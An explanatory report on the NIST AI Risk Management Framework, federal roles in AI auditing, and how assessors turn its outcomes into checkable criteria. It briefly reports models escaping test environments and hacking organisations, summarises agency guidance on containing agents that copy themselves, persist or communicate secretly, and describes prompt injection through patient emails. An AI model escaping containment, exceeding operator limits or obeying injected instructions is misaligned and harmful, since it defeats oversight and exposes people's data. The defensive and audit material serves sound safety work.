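# The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the US federal role in auditing AI

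## The framework, the agencies and the vocabulary of assurance

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary guidance for organisations that build, buy or run artificial intelligence systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency inside the US Department of Commerce, published version 1.0 in January 2023 and is now revising it. The framework lists outcomes for an organisation to work towards under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). It applies to any kind of AI in any sector, so a hospital can use it for a diagnostic tool and a bank for a lending model.

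NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as the probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences. It sets no level of risk tolerance, meaning how much risk to accept, and leaves that decision to the organisation. Two hospitals could therefore apply the framework to the same diagnostic tool and reach opposite decisions about using it without departing from the guidance. An auditor who wants to fail a system has to find a threshold elsewhere, in a law, a contract, an industry rule or the organisation's own policy.

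### Legal origin and drafting

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, part of the annual defence authorisation act, which took effect on 1 January 2021. The provision is now in Title 15, section 278h–1 of the U.S. Code. It gave NIST two years to work with other public and private organisations on "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems", and required the agency to update the framework periodically.

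Congress also specified some of the framework's content. It had to offer methods for building trustworthy AI systems and for assessing whether a system is trustworthy, and to establish common definitions for properties such as safety, robustness, fairness and explainability. It also had to include case studies and align with international standards where appropriate. It could not require anyone to use a specific information technology product or service. Congress authorised $64 million for all of NIST's work under the section in fiscal year 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025. This authorisation permitted spending, but Congress had to appropriate the money separately.

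The drafting took 18 months and drew on more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. NIST began with a formal request for information, then put out a concept paper and two drafts for public comment. It also held three workshops and many smaller meetings. NIST launched the framework on 26 January 2023, a little over three weeks after the two-year mark. The agency calls it a consensus resource, but NIST staff drafted the text, whereas a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) puts its draft standards to a vote of its national members.

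The AI RMF is voluntary in the sense that NIST can do nothing about an organisation that ignores it. Others can still attach consequences to that choice. A customer can write the framework into a contract, and state legislatures have begun to point developers towards it, as Fryc describes in *Incentives or Obligations?*.

### What NIST can and cannot do

NIST is a "non-regulatory agency", as Tabassi, the head of its trustworthy AI programme, put it in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, testimony to two House subcommittees in 2023. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and measurement remains its main business. NIST began evaluating automated fingerprint identification in the 1960s and later evaluated face, iris and speaker recognition. Since the 1990s it has also run the Text Retrieval Conference, which gives researchers shared collections of documents on which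 to compare their search methods. In such work NIST supplies the test data and the metric and publishes how the systems performed, but others decide whether a system is good enough to buy or use.

Section 278h–1 follows that pattern for AI. Congress told NIST to advance frameworks and guidelines and to support technical standards. It also allowed the director to support research on many subjects, including "auditing mechanisms and benchmarks for accuracy, transparency, verifiability, and safety assurance". A 2022 amendment added testbeds, which are physical or virtual facilities for studying how AI systems fail or succumb to attack. The section does not let NIST demand a company's records, enter its offices, fine it or keep its product off the market. NIST needs the developer's agreement to examine an unreleased model.

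A regulator has such powers within the field Congress gave it. The Food and Drug Administration can keep a medical device that contains AI off the market until the manufacturer has shown what the law requires. NIST's publications are binding only when a body with authority makes them so. This has happened in computer security, where a statute allows the Secretary of Commerce to make NIST standards compulsory for federal systems. Private companies follow those standards by choice or because a contract requires it.

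Two other federal bodies often mentioned in discussions of AI oversight do not regulate the AI industry. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President, issues memoranda instructing federal agencies on how to manage their affairs, including how they use and buy AI. These memoranda do not bind private developers directly, but a developer that sells to the government will meet their requirements as contract terms. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress. It audits federal agencies and programmes, for example by examining whether a department has kept track of the AI it uses, and publishes findings and recommendations. Agencies usually respond to these, but GAO cannot force them to make changes, and it has no general mandate to audit private AI companies.

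### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

People in AI policy use "audit" for almost any kind of checking. Product safety has older and stricter terms, and the example of an electric kettle shows how they relate to each other.

The process starts with a **standard**, an agreed document that sets out requirements or a method of testing. A standard for kettles, for example, limits the current that may leak into the metal body and specifies what must happen when the kettle boils dry. A laboratory technician then runs the kettle, lets it boil dry and measures the leakage. This is an **evaluation**, which means testing or measuring what a thing does. The results alone do not determine whether the kettle is acceptable.

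An **audit** compares a product or an organisation with stated criteria and ends in a finding. If the criteria require the factory to test the earth connection of every kettle before it leaves the line, an auditor reads the test records, watches a shift and reports whether the factory tests every kettle. If the laboratory results and the factory audit are both satisfactory, a certification body can issue a **certification**, a formal statement that this model of kettle meets the standard, and the manufacturer may print the certifier's mark on the base.

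**Accreditation** is one level higher. An accreditation body checks whether a laboratory's instruments are calibrated, whether its staff know the method, and whether its sales department can pressure the technicians. It then declares the laboratory competent to carry out particular tests. It does not assess the kettle and may never see one. Certification and accreditation are easy to confuse, and with AI the confusion could be harmful, because a company that hires an accredited auditor has evidence of the auditor's competence but has not yet learned anything about its own model.

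All of this gives the shopper **assurance**, which is justified confidence, held by someone who took no part in the work, that a claim about the product is true. Its strength depends on every earlier step. Assurance is weak if a careful laboratory tests against a weak standard, or if a laboratory that nobody has checked tests against a good one.

Assessments also differ by who does the checking. When the kettle maker tests its own kettles, the assessment is first-party. When a hotel chain tests a sample before ordering, the assessment is second-party, because the chain is a customer with an interest in the result. A third-party assessment comes from a body independent of both maker and buyer. In the AI RMF, NIST recommends as a best practice that the people who verify and validate a model be separate from those who build and use it. This is worth doing, but an assessment by a separate team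 in the same company is still first-party.

Third-party status does not remove every conflict of interest. The manufacturer normally pays the laboratory, so a laboratory that fails too many kettles may lose its business. This is one reason accreditation bodies look at impartiality as well as technical skill.

These terms all apply to AI. A developer that benchmarks its own model conducts a first-party evaluation. A bank that tests a supplier's lending model before signing the contract conducts a second-party evaluation, and an outside firm that compares the bank's AI controls with written criteria conducts a third-party audit.

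The measurements carry over less well to AI. Engineers agree on how to measure leakage current, but NIST lists a "lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" among the obstacles to managing AI risk. It also warns that people can game or oversimplify a metric, and that laboratory results may differ from what happens in use. A kettle changes little after it leaves the factory, whereas a developer can update an AI system the week after the test. Under these conditions, even a competent evaluator may be able to offer only limited assurance.

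The AI RMF describes outcomes but sets no pass mark, and NIST does not certify anyone against it, so it is not a standard of the kind used to test a kettle. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, does contain requirements that a certification body can check. However, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the organisation's management system and does not show that any particular model is safe.

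### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs executive departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the only consultation behind the choice was a poll of the president's social media followers, in which "super intelligence" received 65% of more than 50,000 votes against "superior intelligence".

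The order gives SI the definition that federal law already uses for artificial intelligence, which covers machine-based systems that pursue human-defined objectives by making predictions, recommendations or decisions. Technology companies use the single word "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). A simple program that ranks loan applications can therefore count as SI in a federal document, even though the industry would not call it superintelligent.

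The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence” and Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes*, notes that the order applies only going forward, so existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording until amended. The order also directed the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a statutory definition of SI to Congress within 60 days, a period that ended in late November. Until Congress acts, the change of name does not alter which systems a federal law covers. Wiley Rein sees a practical risk that federal terms will diverge from those in state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance programmes. California's governor has already ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

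NIST uses both the old and new terms. By 30 September it had retitled its main page about the technology *Super intelligence*, but the page still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. A draft that NIST released for comment in November, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), has the new term in its title. ("Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using a model.) The revised AI RMF will be a new document, so it may well have a different title.

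NIST's centre for testing advanced AI has had three names in about three years. The Commerce Department set it up as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025, the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). After the September order, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reports and agreements from each period use the name current at the time, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page still displays a "CAISI" assessment from the summer of 2026.

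The 2025 change affected the centre's work as well as its name. The department adjusted the centre's priorities and made it industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, as SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, reported at the time. The 2026 change looks cosmetic by comparison, because the duties that SSTI quoted from the 2025 announcement reappear on NIST's current page almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Like the rest of NIST, it has no licensing power.

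### Three federal jobs in dispute

Proposals for a stronger federal role in auditing AI tend to run together three jobs that the kettle keeps apart.

The first is to write the audit methods, which set out what an auditor should examine, which tests to run and how to report the results. NIST already comes closest to this because section 278h–1 lets it support auditing mechanisms and benchmarks, though only as voluntary guidance.

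A federal agency could also accredit the auditors, deciding which firms and laboratories are competent and independent enough for others to rely on. NIST's National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program has accredited testing and calibration laboratories in other fields for decades. Section 278h–1 does not mention accrediting AI auditors.

The remaining job is to approve the models, so that a developer would need the government's permission before release. No federal agency approves kettles before they go on sale, though the Consumer Product Safety Commission can act against a dangerous one once it is in the shops. Approving AI models would be more like approving new medicines, which a company may not market until the Food and Drug Administration has approved them. Congress has given no agency a general power of that kind over AI models.

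## What the framework asks an organisation to do

Anyone who writes audit methods, accredits auditors or approves models needs some view of what a careful organisation does about AI risk. The AI RMF is the federal government's general account of this. Its first part explains how to think about risk and trustworthiness, and its second, which NIST calls the Core, lists outcomes under the four functions.

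### Risk and who bears it

NIST gives no formula for combining the two parts of a risk, its probability and the size of its consequences. The simplest way is to multiply them. For example, a hospital might be considering buying software that sorts chest X-rays so that radiologists read the most urgent ones first. One possible fault has a 10% chance of delaying 100 patients in a year, and another has a 0.1% chance of delaying 10,000. Multiplication gives an expected 10 delayed patients for each, but the hospital could cope with the first fault and might not with the second. An outsider will learn little from the hospital's risk scores until it has written down how it weighs rare, large harms against frequent, small ones.

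NIST groups the possible harms by who or what suffers them:

- Harm to people includes damage to someone's rights, safety or livelihood, discrimination against a group, and damage to society as a whole, for example to democratic participation.
- Harm to an organisation includes disrupted operations, lost money and a damaged reputation.
- Harm to an ecosystem affects things that depend on each other, such as the financial system, supply chains or the natural environment.

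Companies already have procedures for managing harms to themselves, and NIST wants them to manage AI risk together with their other major risks. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) describes a draft, which the agency released in October 2026, that would have organisations express all their technology risks, including those from AI, in financial, mission and reputational terms. This helps directors compare risks, but it can also hide harm to outsiders. If a bank's model wrongly rejects a loan applicant, for example, the bank may record only the risk of a lawsuit. Under the AI RMF, the applicant's loss counts even if it never costs the bank anything.

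### Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

NIST lists seven characteristics that make an AI system trustworthy and takes several of the definitions from ISO standards. The right-hand column applies each characteristic to the hospital's X-ray software.

| Characteristic | Meaning | A question for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Evidence shows that the system meets the needs of its intended use, and it goes on doing so without failure for a given time under given conditions | Does it find the urgent cases among our own patients, and will it still do so next year? |
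| Safe | Under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Can an X-ray with a low ranking lie unread for days? |
| Secure and resilient | It resists attack, withstands unexpected events and returns to normal afterwards | What happens if someone tampers with the images? |
| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, and someone answers for the results | Who tells a patient that a ranking error delayed the diagnosis? |
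| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system reached an output and what the output means in its setting | Can a radiologist find out why the software ranked an image low? |
| Privacy-enhanced | The design protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over their information | Does the supplier keep copies of the images? |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The organisation deals with harmful bias and discrimination | Does the software miss more urgent cases among women than among men? |

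Validity and reliability are the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, since software meant to detect collapsed lungs is no use if it can't detect them, even if it is secure, private and well explained. Accountability and transparency relate to all the other characteristics, because an outsider can hardly tell whether an opaque system is fair or secure.

NIST treats bias as a broader problem than unrepresentative data. It distinguishes bias in institutions and society, bias in data and calculations, and bias in how people think, and notes that each can arise without prejudiced intent. The X-ray software could show all three. The hospital may have sent fewer poor patients for X-rays in the past, the training images may come mostly from men, and a tired radiologist may trust the ranking too much. Reducing these biases would not guarantee fairness. A system whose predictions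 are balanced across demographic groups may, for instance, be unusable for people with disabilities.

The characteristics can conflict with each other. A more accurate model may be harder to interpret, and a more interpretable one may expose private data. Where data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy, which affects decisions about fairness. NIST does not rank the characteristics. It notes that measurement can show how large a trade-off is but not how to resolve it, because that depends on the values at stake. It wants organisations to resolve such conflicts openly and explain their reasons.

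NIST also describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". An assessor therefore cannot add up scores for the seven characteristics and let excellent privacy make up for poor accuracy. A written record of what the organisation gave up, how much of it, and who agreed is more useful than a total score.

### How the Core fits together

The 4 functions are divided into 19 categories, which are divided into 72 subcategories. NIST numbers them, so MAP 1.5 is the fifth subcategory in the first category of Map. Each subcategory describes an outcome, such as a working inventory of AI systems, and the organisation decides how to achieve it.

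NIST expects most organisations to begin with Govern, go on to Map and then to Measure or Manage, and return to earlier steps as things change, but it does not intend the list as a checklist or a fixed sequence. An organisation may also pick only the subcategories that suit its needs and resources. A company that claims to "use the AI RMF" may therefore have worked through all 72 subcategories or only ten, so a customer should ask which ones. In 2023 NIST also left for future work how to measure whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy.

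### Govern

Govern concerns the organisation as a whole, and work on it continues throughout the other functions. Its six categories cover:

- policies, including knowledge of the relevant laws, an inventory of AI systems, regular reviews and a safe way to retire a system
- clear roles, staff training and the responsibility of executives for decisions about AI risk (GOVERN 2.3)
- a diverse workforce, and a defined division of work between people and AI systems
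- a culture in which staff put safety first, document risks and share information about incidents
- ways for people outside the development team to give feedback
- risks from suppliers, including a plan for the failure of a high-risk outside system (GOVERN 6.2).

NIST assigns governance to management, senior leadership and the board of directors, though legal and compliance staff will write most of the documents. These include the AI policy, an inventory of AI systems, a list of who is responsible for what, and a timetable for reviews. A hospital's policy might forbid departments from using clinical AI until the medical director has approved it in writing.

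Without this groundwork, the radiology department could buy the X-ray software from its own budget and never enter it in an inventory. The hospital's risk staff would not know that it needed testing. If the rankings went wrong one night, the doctors on duty might not know who had the authority to turn off the software.

NIST acknowledges that using the AI RMF will not create accountability or the right incentives without commitment from senior leaders. Good paperwork is therefore weak evidence by itself, and an assessor will learn more from a case where an executive used the policy to delay or refuse a system than from the policy's wording.

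### Map

Map deals with one system in one setting. The people who plan to build or buy the system record its purpose, its users, the laws that apply and their own assumptions (MAP 1.1). They describe the type of system and the limits of its knowledge. They set out the benefits and costs they expect, the skills operators need, how people will oversee the system, and the risks in any parts supplied by other companies. Finally, they estimate the likelihood and size of each impact, good or bad, on people and society (MAP 5.1).

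This takes a mixed group, which at the hospital would include radiologists, IT and purchasing staff, lawyers and someone who can speak for patients, since NIST wants views from outside the project team. The group describes the system's context and assesses its impacts, which should provide enough information for a first decision on whether to go ahead. The hospital might discover that its backlog comes from a shortage of radiologists at weekends, which ranking software would not fix.

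If an organisation skips Map, it may test for the wrong things. Measure has thirteen subcategories on evaluating a system for trustworthiness, and eight of them refer to what the organisation identified in Map. If nobody at the hospital had recorded that a fifth of its patients are children, the testers would have no particular reason to check whether software trained on adult X-rays can read a child's.

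MAP 1.5, the subcategory on risk tolerance, reads in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." An organisation should first look for limits that already apply to it in law, regulation, or industry and professional rules. If it finds none, NIST asks it to define its own "reasonable" tolerance but doesn't explain what counts as reasonable.

A risk tolerance is useful if a test result could show that the system exceeds it. Suppose a hospital takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year, and 200 of them show an urgent condition. The hospital might accept software that wrongly ranks no more than 4 of those 200 as routine, provided that a radiologist reads every image within 24 hours. No test could contradict a statement such as "we have a low tolerance for patient harm".

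Several other subcategories depend on this one. The organisation uses its tolerance to decide how much risk management a system needs (GOVERN 1.3) and how widely to consult (MEASURE 1.3). Before deployment, it should demonstrate that the remaining risk does not exceed the tolerance (MEASURE 2.6). The date on the document matters because NIST lets organisations carry out the functions in any order, and an organisation that chooses its tolerance after seeing the test results can make almost any system pass.

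NIST sets one limit on this freedom. If significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risks are present, the organisation should safely stop development and deployment until it can manage the risks. But NIST gives no test for recognising a catastrophic risk, and the organisation itself decides whether it faces one. NIST also admits that where people cannot yet say how much risk is tolerable, a risk management framework may not be ready to use. This probably matters most for the newest and most capable models, for which no industry rules set an agreed limit on the worst possible harms.

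### Measure

In Measure, an organisation gathers evidence about the risks it has listed. It chooses methods for measuring them, starting with the most significant risks, and evaluates the system against the seven characteristics and for its environmental impact. It then tracks the risks over time and checks how well its measurements work. NIST wants systems tested before deployment and regularly afterwards, in conditions similar to actual use, and wants the uncertainty of the results reported.

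Testing specialists do most of the measurement work, with help from domain experts. Their main output is a report that documents the data, metrics and tools they used, and how far the results apply beyond the test conditions. Under MEASURE 1.1, they also list the risks that they will not or cannot measure. Without this list, a reader who sees good results cannot tell whether any risks went untested.

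The hospital would also need to know what share of urgent cases its radiologists miss now. If the software misses 3%, that could be better or worse than their current rate. NIST calls for a human baseline of this kind, but acknowledges that one is hard to construct because AI systems carry out tasks differently from people.

A hospital that skipped Measure would have to rely on the supplier's figures, which may come from other hospitals with newer scanners and different patients. It might also take a lack of bad results as a sign that the risk is low. NIST warns that when an organisation cannot measure a risk properly, the risk may be either high or low.

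In MEASURE 1.3, NIST calls for regular assessments that involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both. Independent review is meant to reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest. Because the assessments should be regular, a single review before launch is not enough.

The wording is loose, though. A developer could bring in an engineer from another team who reports to the same executive and owns shares in the company. The assessors need only be "involved", so they might have no say over which tests to run and no right to publish what they find. Buyers can meet this subcategory very easily. Nobody at the hospital built the X-ray software, so every employee qualifies as an assessor, including the manager who chose it and would be embarrassed if it failed.

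An organisation that takes assessment seriously will record who did it, whom they report to, who paid them and what they had access to. It will also keep the assessors' original findings, so that later readers can see whether management softened them.

### Manage

Under Manage, an organisation acts on what it has learned. Its managers decide whether to go ahead, rank the risks and choose a response to the most serious ones. They also plan how to keep the system useful, supervise outside suppliers and monitor the system once it is running. This needs people with authority and a budget, and the operators who will notice the first signs of trouble. The documents include a record of the decision, a plan for treating the risks, a monitoring plan and a statement of the risks that remain. NIST wants those remaining risks documented for both buyers and end users.

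An organisation can mitigate a risk, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. The hospital could mitigate the risk of missing cases by having a radiologist check a sample of the low-ranked images every hour. It could avoid one risk by not using the software on children. It could transfer some of the cost of an error to the supplier by contract, although the patient would still suffer the injury.

An organisation that neglects the Manage function can test its systems thoroughly without making them safer. Testers may find that the software performs badly with portable X-ray machines, but patients don't benefit until the hospital changes how it uses the software.

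Under MANAGE 1.1, the organisation decides whether the system achieves its intended purposes and whether development or deployment should go ahead. The two answers can differ. For example, the X-ray software might rank images accurately but miss more urgent cases than the hospital will tolerate, or it might be safe but save no time. NIST adds that the organisation should consider workable non-AI alternatives (MANAGE 2.1).

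MANAGE 1.1 does not specify who decides whether an AI system should proceed, but GOVERN 2.3 makes executives responsible for decisions about risk. A convincing record would show that someone with the power to refuse had the test results and the risk tolerance before launch, and wrote down their reasons and any conditions. A meeting held after the hospital had signed the contract and announced the launch date would be much weaker evidence.

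If the results exceed the tolerance, the hospital can stop using the software, fix it, limit it to fewer patients or raise the tolerance. NIST expects tolerances to change over time, so raising one does not in itself breach the guidance. The record should show who raised it and why.

**Switching a system off (MANAGE 2.4).** The organisation should be able to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. Roughly, this means replacing the system, taking it out of the decision, or turning it off. The means to do this have to be in place and in use, and staff have to understand their responsibilities.

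At the hospital, the night-shift radiologist would need permission to ignore the ranking and read images in order of arrival, and the image viewer would have to work without the ranking. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the hospital can disconnect from it but cannot shut it down for other customers, so the contract should specify whom to call and how quickly they must act. Running a drill, which MANAGE 2.4 does not mention, is the easiest way to find out whether the arrangement works.

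### What the 2026 incident guidance adds

The AI RMF is brief on what to do when something goes wrong. Under Manage, an organisation has procedures for responding to risks it did not foresee (MANAGE 2.3) and includes incident response in its monitoring plan (MANAGE 4.1). It also tells affected people about incidents and errors, and documents how it dealt with them (MANAGE 4.3). NIST did not define an incident, grade incidents by severity or specify what evidence to keep.

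The agency has started to fill this gap. On 14 May 2026 it held a workshop with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere, and in November it published the findings as Internal Report 8621. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the findings cover attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Slides from the workshop, NIST's *AI Incident Management*, set out separate plans to update existing cybersecurity practices to cover attacks on AI and to develop new recommendations on misuse and malfunction.

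Malfunctions need separate treatment because a security team may find nothing to investigate. If an update makes the X-ray software worse, there is no intruder, and the only sign may be a slow rise in late diagnoses. It may also be unclear whether the developer or the hospital should investigate. The workshop report, Report 8621, lists the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as an area for further work, along with monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing, but organisations cannot yet use it as a procedure. NIST also plans to update SP 800-61, its general guidance on cybersecurity incidents, which it last revised in April 2025.

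In October 2026, NIST's CAISI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave more concrete advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

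The ten practices are voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents (systems that carry out actions by themselves) on long tasks with little human supervision. Organisations that deploy such agents may also find the practices useful. The hospital's ranking software is not an agent of this kind.

NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment or contacts an outsider without permission could cause such an incident, even if no third party is harmed. If an attacker tricked the agent into making the payment, the agencies would treat the action as instructed, so it would not count as the primary cause of a control incident. The definition also covers actions inside a company's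 own test environment. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

Most of the detailed advice is about preparation. Organisations should:

- give an agent only the access that its task requires, and send any network traffic through a monitored gateway
- state the task and its limits clearly in the agent's instructions
- find and restrict any means by which an agent could copy itself, persist after a task or communicate in secret
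- write a policy that matches responses to particular scenarios, and build the means to block or terminate an agent quickly
- attack their own controls on purpose before relying on them, and run drills
- decide in advance what counts as an incident or a near-miss and how to score its severity
- open a channel through which outsiders can report problems, and work with independent external auditors.

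The key practices go further than the AI RMF in two places. MANAGE 2.4 calls for a way to turn a system off, and the key practices also call for speed, automatic enforcement and decisions made beforehand. MEASURE 1.3 allows a company to use its own staff as assessors, but the key practices recommend outside auditors.

During and after an incident, the organisation should collect, keep and analyse evidence, and check and strengthen its containment before letting agents resume work. Logging therefore has to start before any incident. Johnson notes that the agencies also want executives who have been told the risks to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. A restart then resembles a new decision under MANAGE 1.1, with the incident as evidence.

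The last three practices concern reporting to affected parties, the government and the public. MANAGE 4.3 already covers reporting to affected communities, but the AI RMF does not include notifying the government, which remains voluntary under the key practices.

The agencies warn against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems during tests. But Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress in October that the leading companies rely almost entirely on AI for this because their tests generate so much data.

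### The revision ordered in 2025

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which directed NIST to revise the AI RMF. According to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary*, the agency is to eliminate references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The plan also called for more work on AI incident response, which led to the incident workshop.

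The White House gave general reasons for the cuts. According to Andrews, in *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, it wanted to remove barriers to innovation and protect free speech, and argued that AI sold to the government should reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas". Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the government should not act as a "Ministry of AI Truth". He saw no reason to weaken the framework by deleting "some of the real risks that AI poses".

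Taken literally, the instruction would change less than either side's language suggests. The 2023 text contains neither "misinformation" nor "climate change", although MEASURE 2.12 covers the environmental impact of training and running models. Diversity, equity and inclusion do appear, most plainly in the title of Govern's third category, and MAP 1.2 mentions demographic diversity. These passages concern who takes part in an organisation's decisions, not what a model tells its users, so the White House's argument about truthful AI has little bearing on them.

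A careless edit could still delete the whole third category of Govern, including GOVERN 3.2, under which an organisation defines who oversees an AI system and how. A broad reading of the instruction might also cover the evaluation of fairness and bias in MEASURE 2.11. If that were removed, the hospital would lose a prompt to check whether its software works as well for women as for men, which is a question of accuracy as much as of equity. However, the notice does not mention fairness or bias, and NIST could not drop the subject entirely without a change in the law, because the 2020 Act requires the framework to include a common definition of fairness.

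NIST had not published a revised text by early December 2026, more than sixteen months after the instruction. In August, its website described the revision as "in progress". Version 1.0 therefore remains the text to assess against, and an assessor should note the version number in any report. Under NIST's numbering system, a minor revision would become version 1.1, and a major one would change the first number.

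## Turning the framework into criteria an assessor can check

Version 1.0 lists 72 outcomes for an assessor to look for but sets no pass mark for any of them. For example, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) says under GOVERN 2.1 that an organisation should document who is responsible for AI risk and make this "clear to individuals and teams throughout the organization". Suppose two assessors visit the hospital that uses the X-ray software. One reads a complete, signed chart of responsibilities and reports that the hospital achieves the outcome. The other asks ten people on the night shift who may turn the software off, finds that three of them don't know, and reports that the hospital does not achieve it. The second assessor has taken more of the wording into account, but she would struggle to explain why it is a failure if three in ten staff don't know, but not if one in ten don't.

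MEASURE 2.7 states only that an AI system's security and resilience "are evaluated and documented", so an insecure system can satisfy it. A hospital would meet this criterion if it tested its software, found that any visitor could tamper with the rankings, and filed the report. MEASURE 2.6 is stricter, but how strict depends on the risk tolerance that the organisation has chosen.

In comments on the drafts, BSA, a trade group for software companies, asked NIST to include benchmarks for monitoring whether an organisation follows its own governance policies. An early NIST concept paper also proposed "Tiers" alongside the Core and profiles, a term the agency's Cybersecurity Framework uses for grades of how rigorous an organisation's practices are. Version 1.0 has neither the benchmarks nor the tiers, so an assessor has to get criteria from somewhere else.

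### From outcome to finding

NIST prescribes no method for this, but an assessor can do it in six steps:

1. Scope: name the system, version, site, users and period, and state what the assessment leaves out.
2. Outcome: take the wording of the subcategory and split it into parts that can fail separately.
3. Question: for each part, write a question that a person, a document or a test can answer.
4. Evidence: decide what would answer the question and who will select it.
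5. Criterion: write down which answers would count as a failure, and where that rule comes from.
6. Finding: compare the evidence with the criterion, and report the result along with anything the assessor could not check.

The first five steps are planning, and the assessor should finish them before collecting any evidence. Otherwise the hospital may suspect that she fitted the criterion to the result. NIST suggests that organisations document how they determine their risk tolerance, and this record is a good place to look for a rule. If no rule exists there or in a law, contract or policy, the assessor can propose one, ask someone with authority at the organisation to accept it, and say in the report that she proposed it.

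**Governance documents (GOVERN 2.1).** The scope might be the X-ray software as the radiology department used it over the past year, on day and night shifts. The outcome has two parts, that responsibilities are documented and that staff understand them, because a chart of responsibilities can exist without anyone having read it. The assessor can take questions from the AI RMF Playbook, NIST's online collection of suggestions for each subcategory. Its *Govern* chapter includes the question of who is ultimately responsible for the AI's decisions and whether that person knows its intended uses and limitations. The assessor could ask more concretely who may take the software out of use at three in the morning, and whether the people on duty know who that is.

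The evidence would include the chart, the minutes of the meeting that approved it, and interviews. The assessor should choose the interviewees from the duty rota herself, since a manager asked to choose them will probably send the best informed.

The hospital's policy may already allow the radiologist on duty to suspend any clinical software, which gives the assessor most of her criterion. The chart must name one person and a deputy for each task in the policy, and everyone she interviews must know who can suspend the software. The policy doesn't require everyone to know this, so the assessor proposes that requirement and the medical director accepts it before the interviews. She might find that the hospital has documented the roles, and that they are clear to all eight people she interviewed on the day shift but not to three of the ten on the night shift. A colleague using the same criterion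 would probably reach the same finding, and the hospital would know whom to train.

**Security testing (MEASURE 2.7).** Suppose the hospital also plans to use a large language model to read patients' emails, look up their records and draft replies for a nurse to send. An attacker could try to hide instructions in an email so that the model follows them instead of the hospital's, which is called prompt injection. The draft reply might then include another patient's test results.

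The scope has to cover the whole assistant, including its access to records and the nurse's screen. A test of the language model alone would miss the connection through which the data could leak. The outcome again includes both security and resilience, so the assessor could ask whether someone who can only send emails can obtain another patient's data, and how quickly staff could cut off the assistant's access to records after an attack.

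NIST suggests red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system, as a source of evidence. The Playbook entry, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.7*, also recommends using these exercises to find mismatches between a system's claimed and actual performance. One possible metric, quoted in EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, is "time-to-bypass", or how long testers take to get around a safeguard. The assessor would want the full log of attacks, including failed ones, and a note of how much time and access the testers had.

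In its comments on the second draft of the framework, Adversa AI argued that testing under this subcategory should start from a threat model, a description of possible attackers and their methods. The company sells AI security testing, so it had a commercial interest in this recommendation. But it was right that without a threat model, a hospital could call almost any scan an evaluation.

The hospital might decide that it can't accept even one leaked record. Its criterion would then require that 500 attacks of agreed types disclose no records, and that staff cut off access within ten minutes in a drill. If the testers obtain records in four of the 500 attacks, the hospital has achieved MEASURE 2.7 as NIST words it but failed its own criterion. The report should include both results.

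### What NIST's companion documents add

The Playbook is most helpful for writing questions and choosing evidence. Under GOVERN 1.6, which covers the inventory of AI systems, NIST says a good inventory should make it quick to answer questions such as "when was this model last refreshed?" and to find out how many users a model affects. An assessor can put these questions to the hospital during the visit and time the answers. Under GOVERN 1.4, NIST lists thirteen subjects for an organisation's documentation policies, including the business case, the training data, the alternatives considered and the test results.

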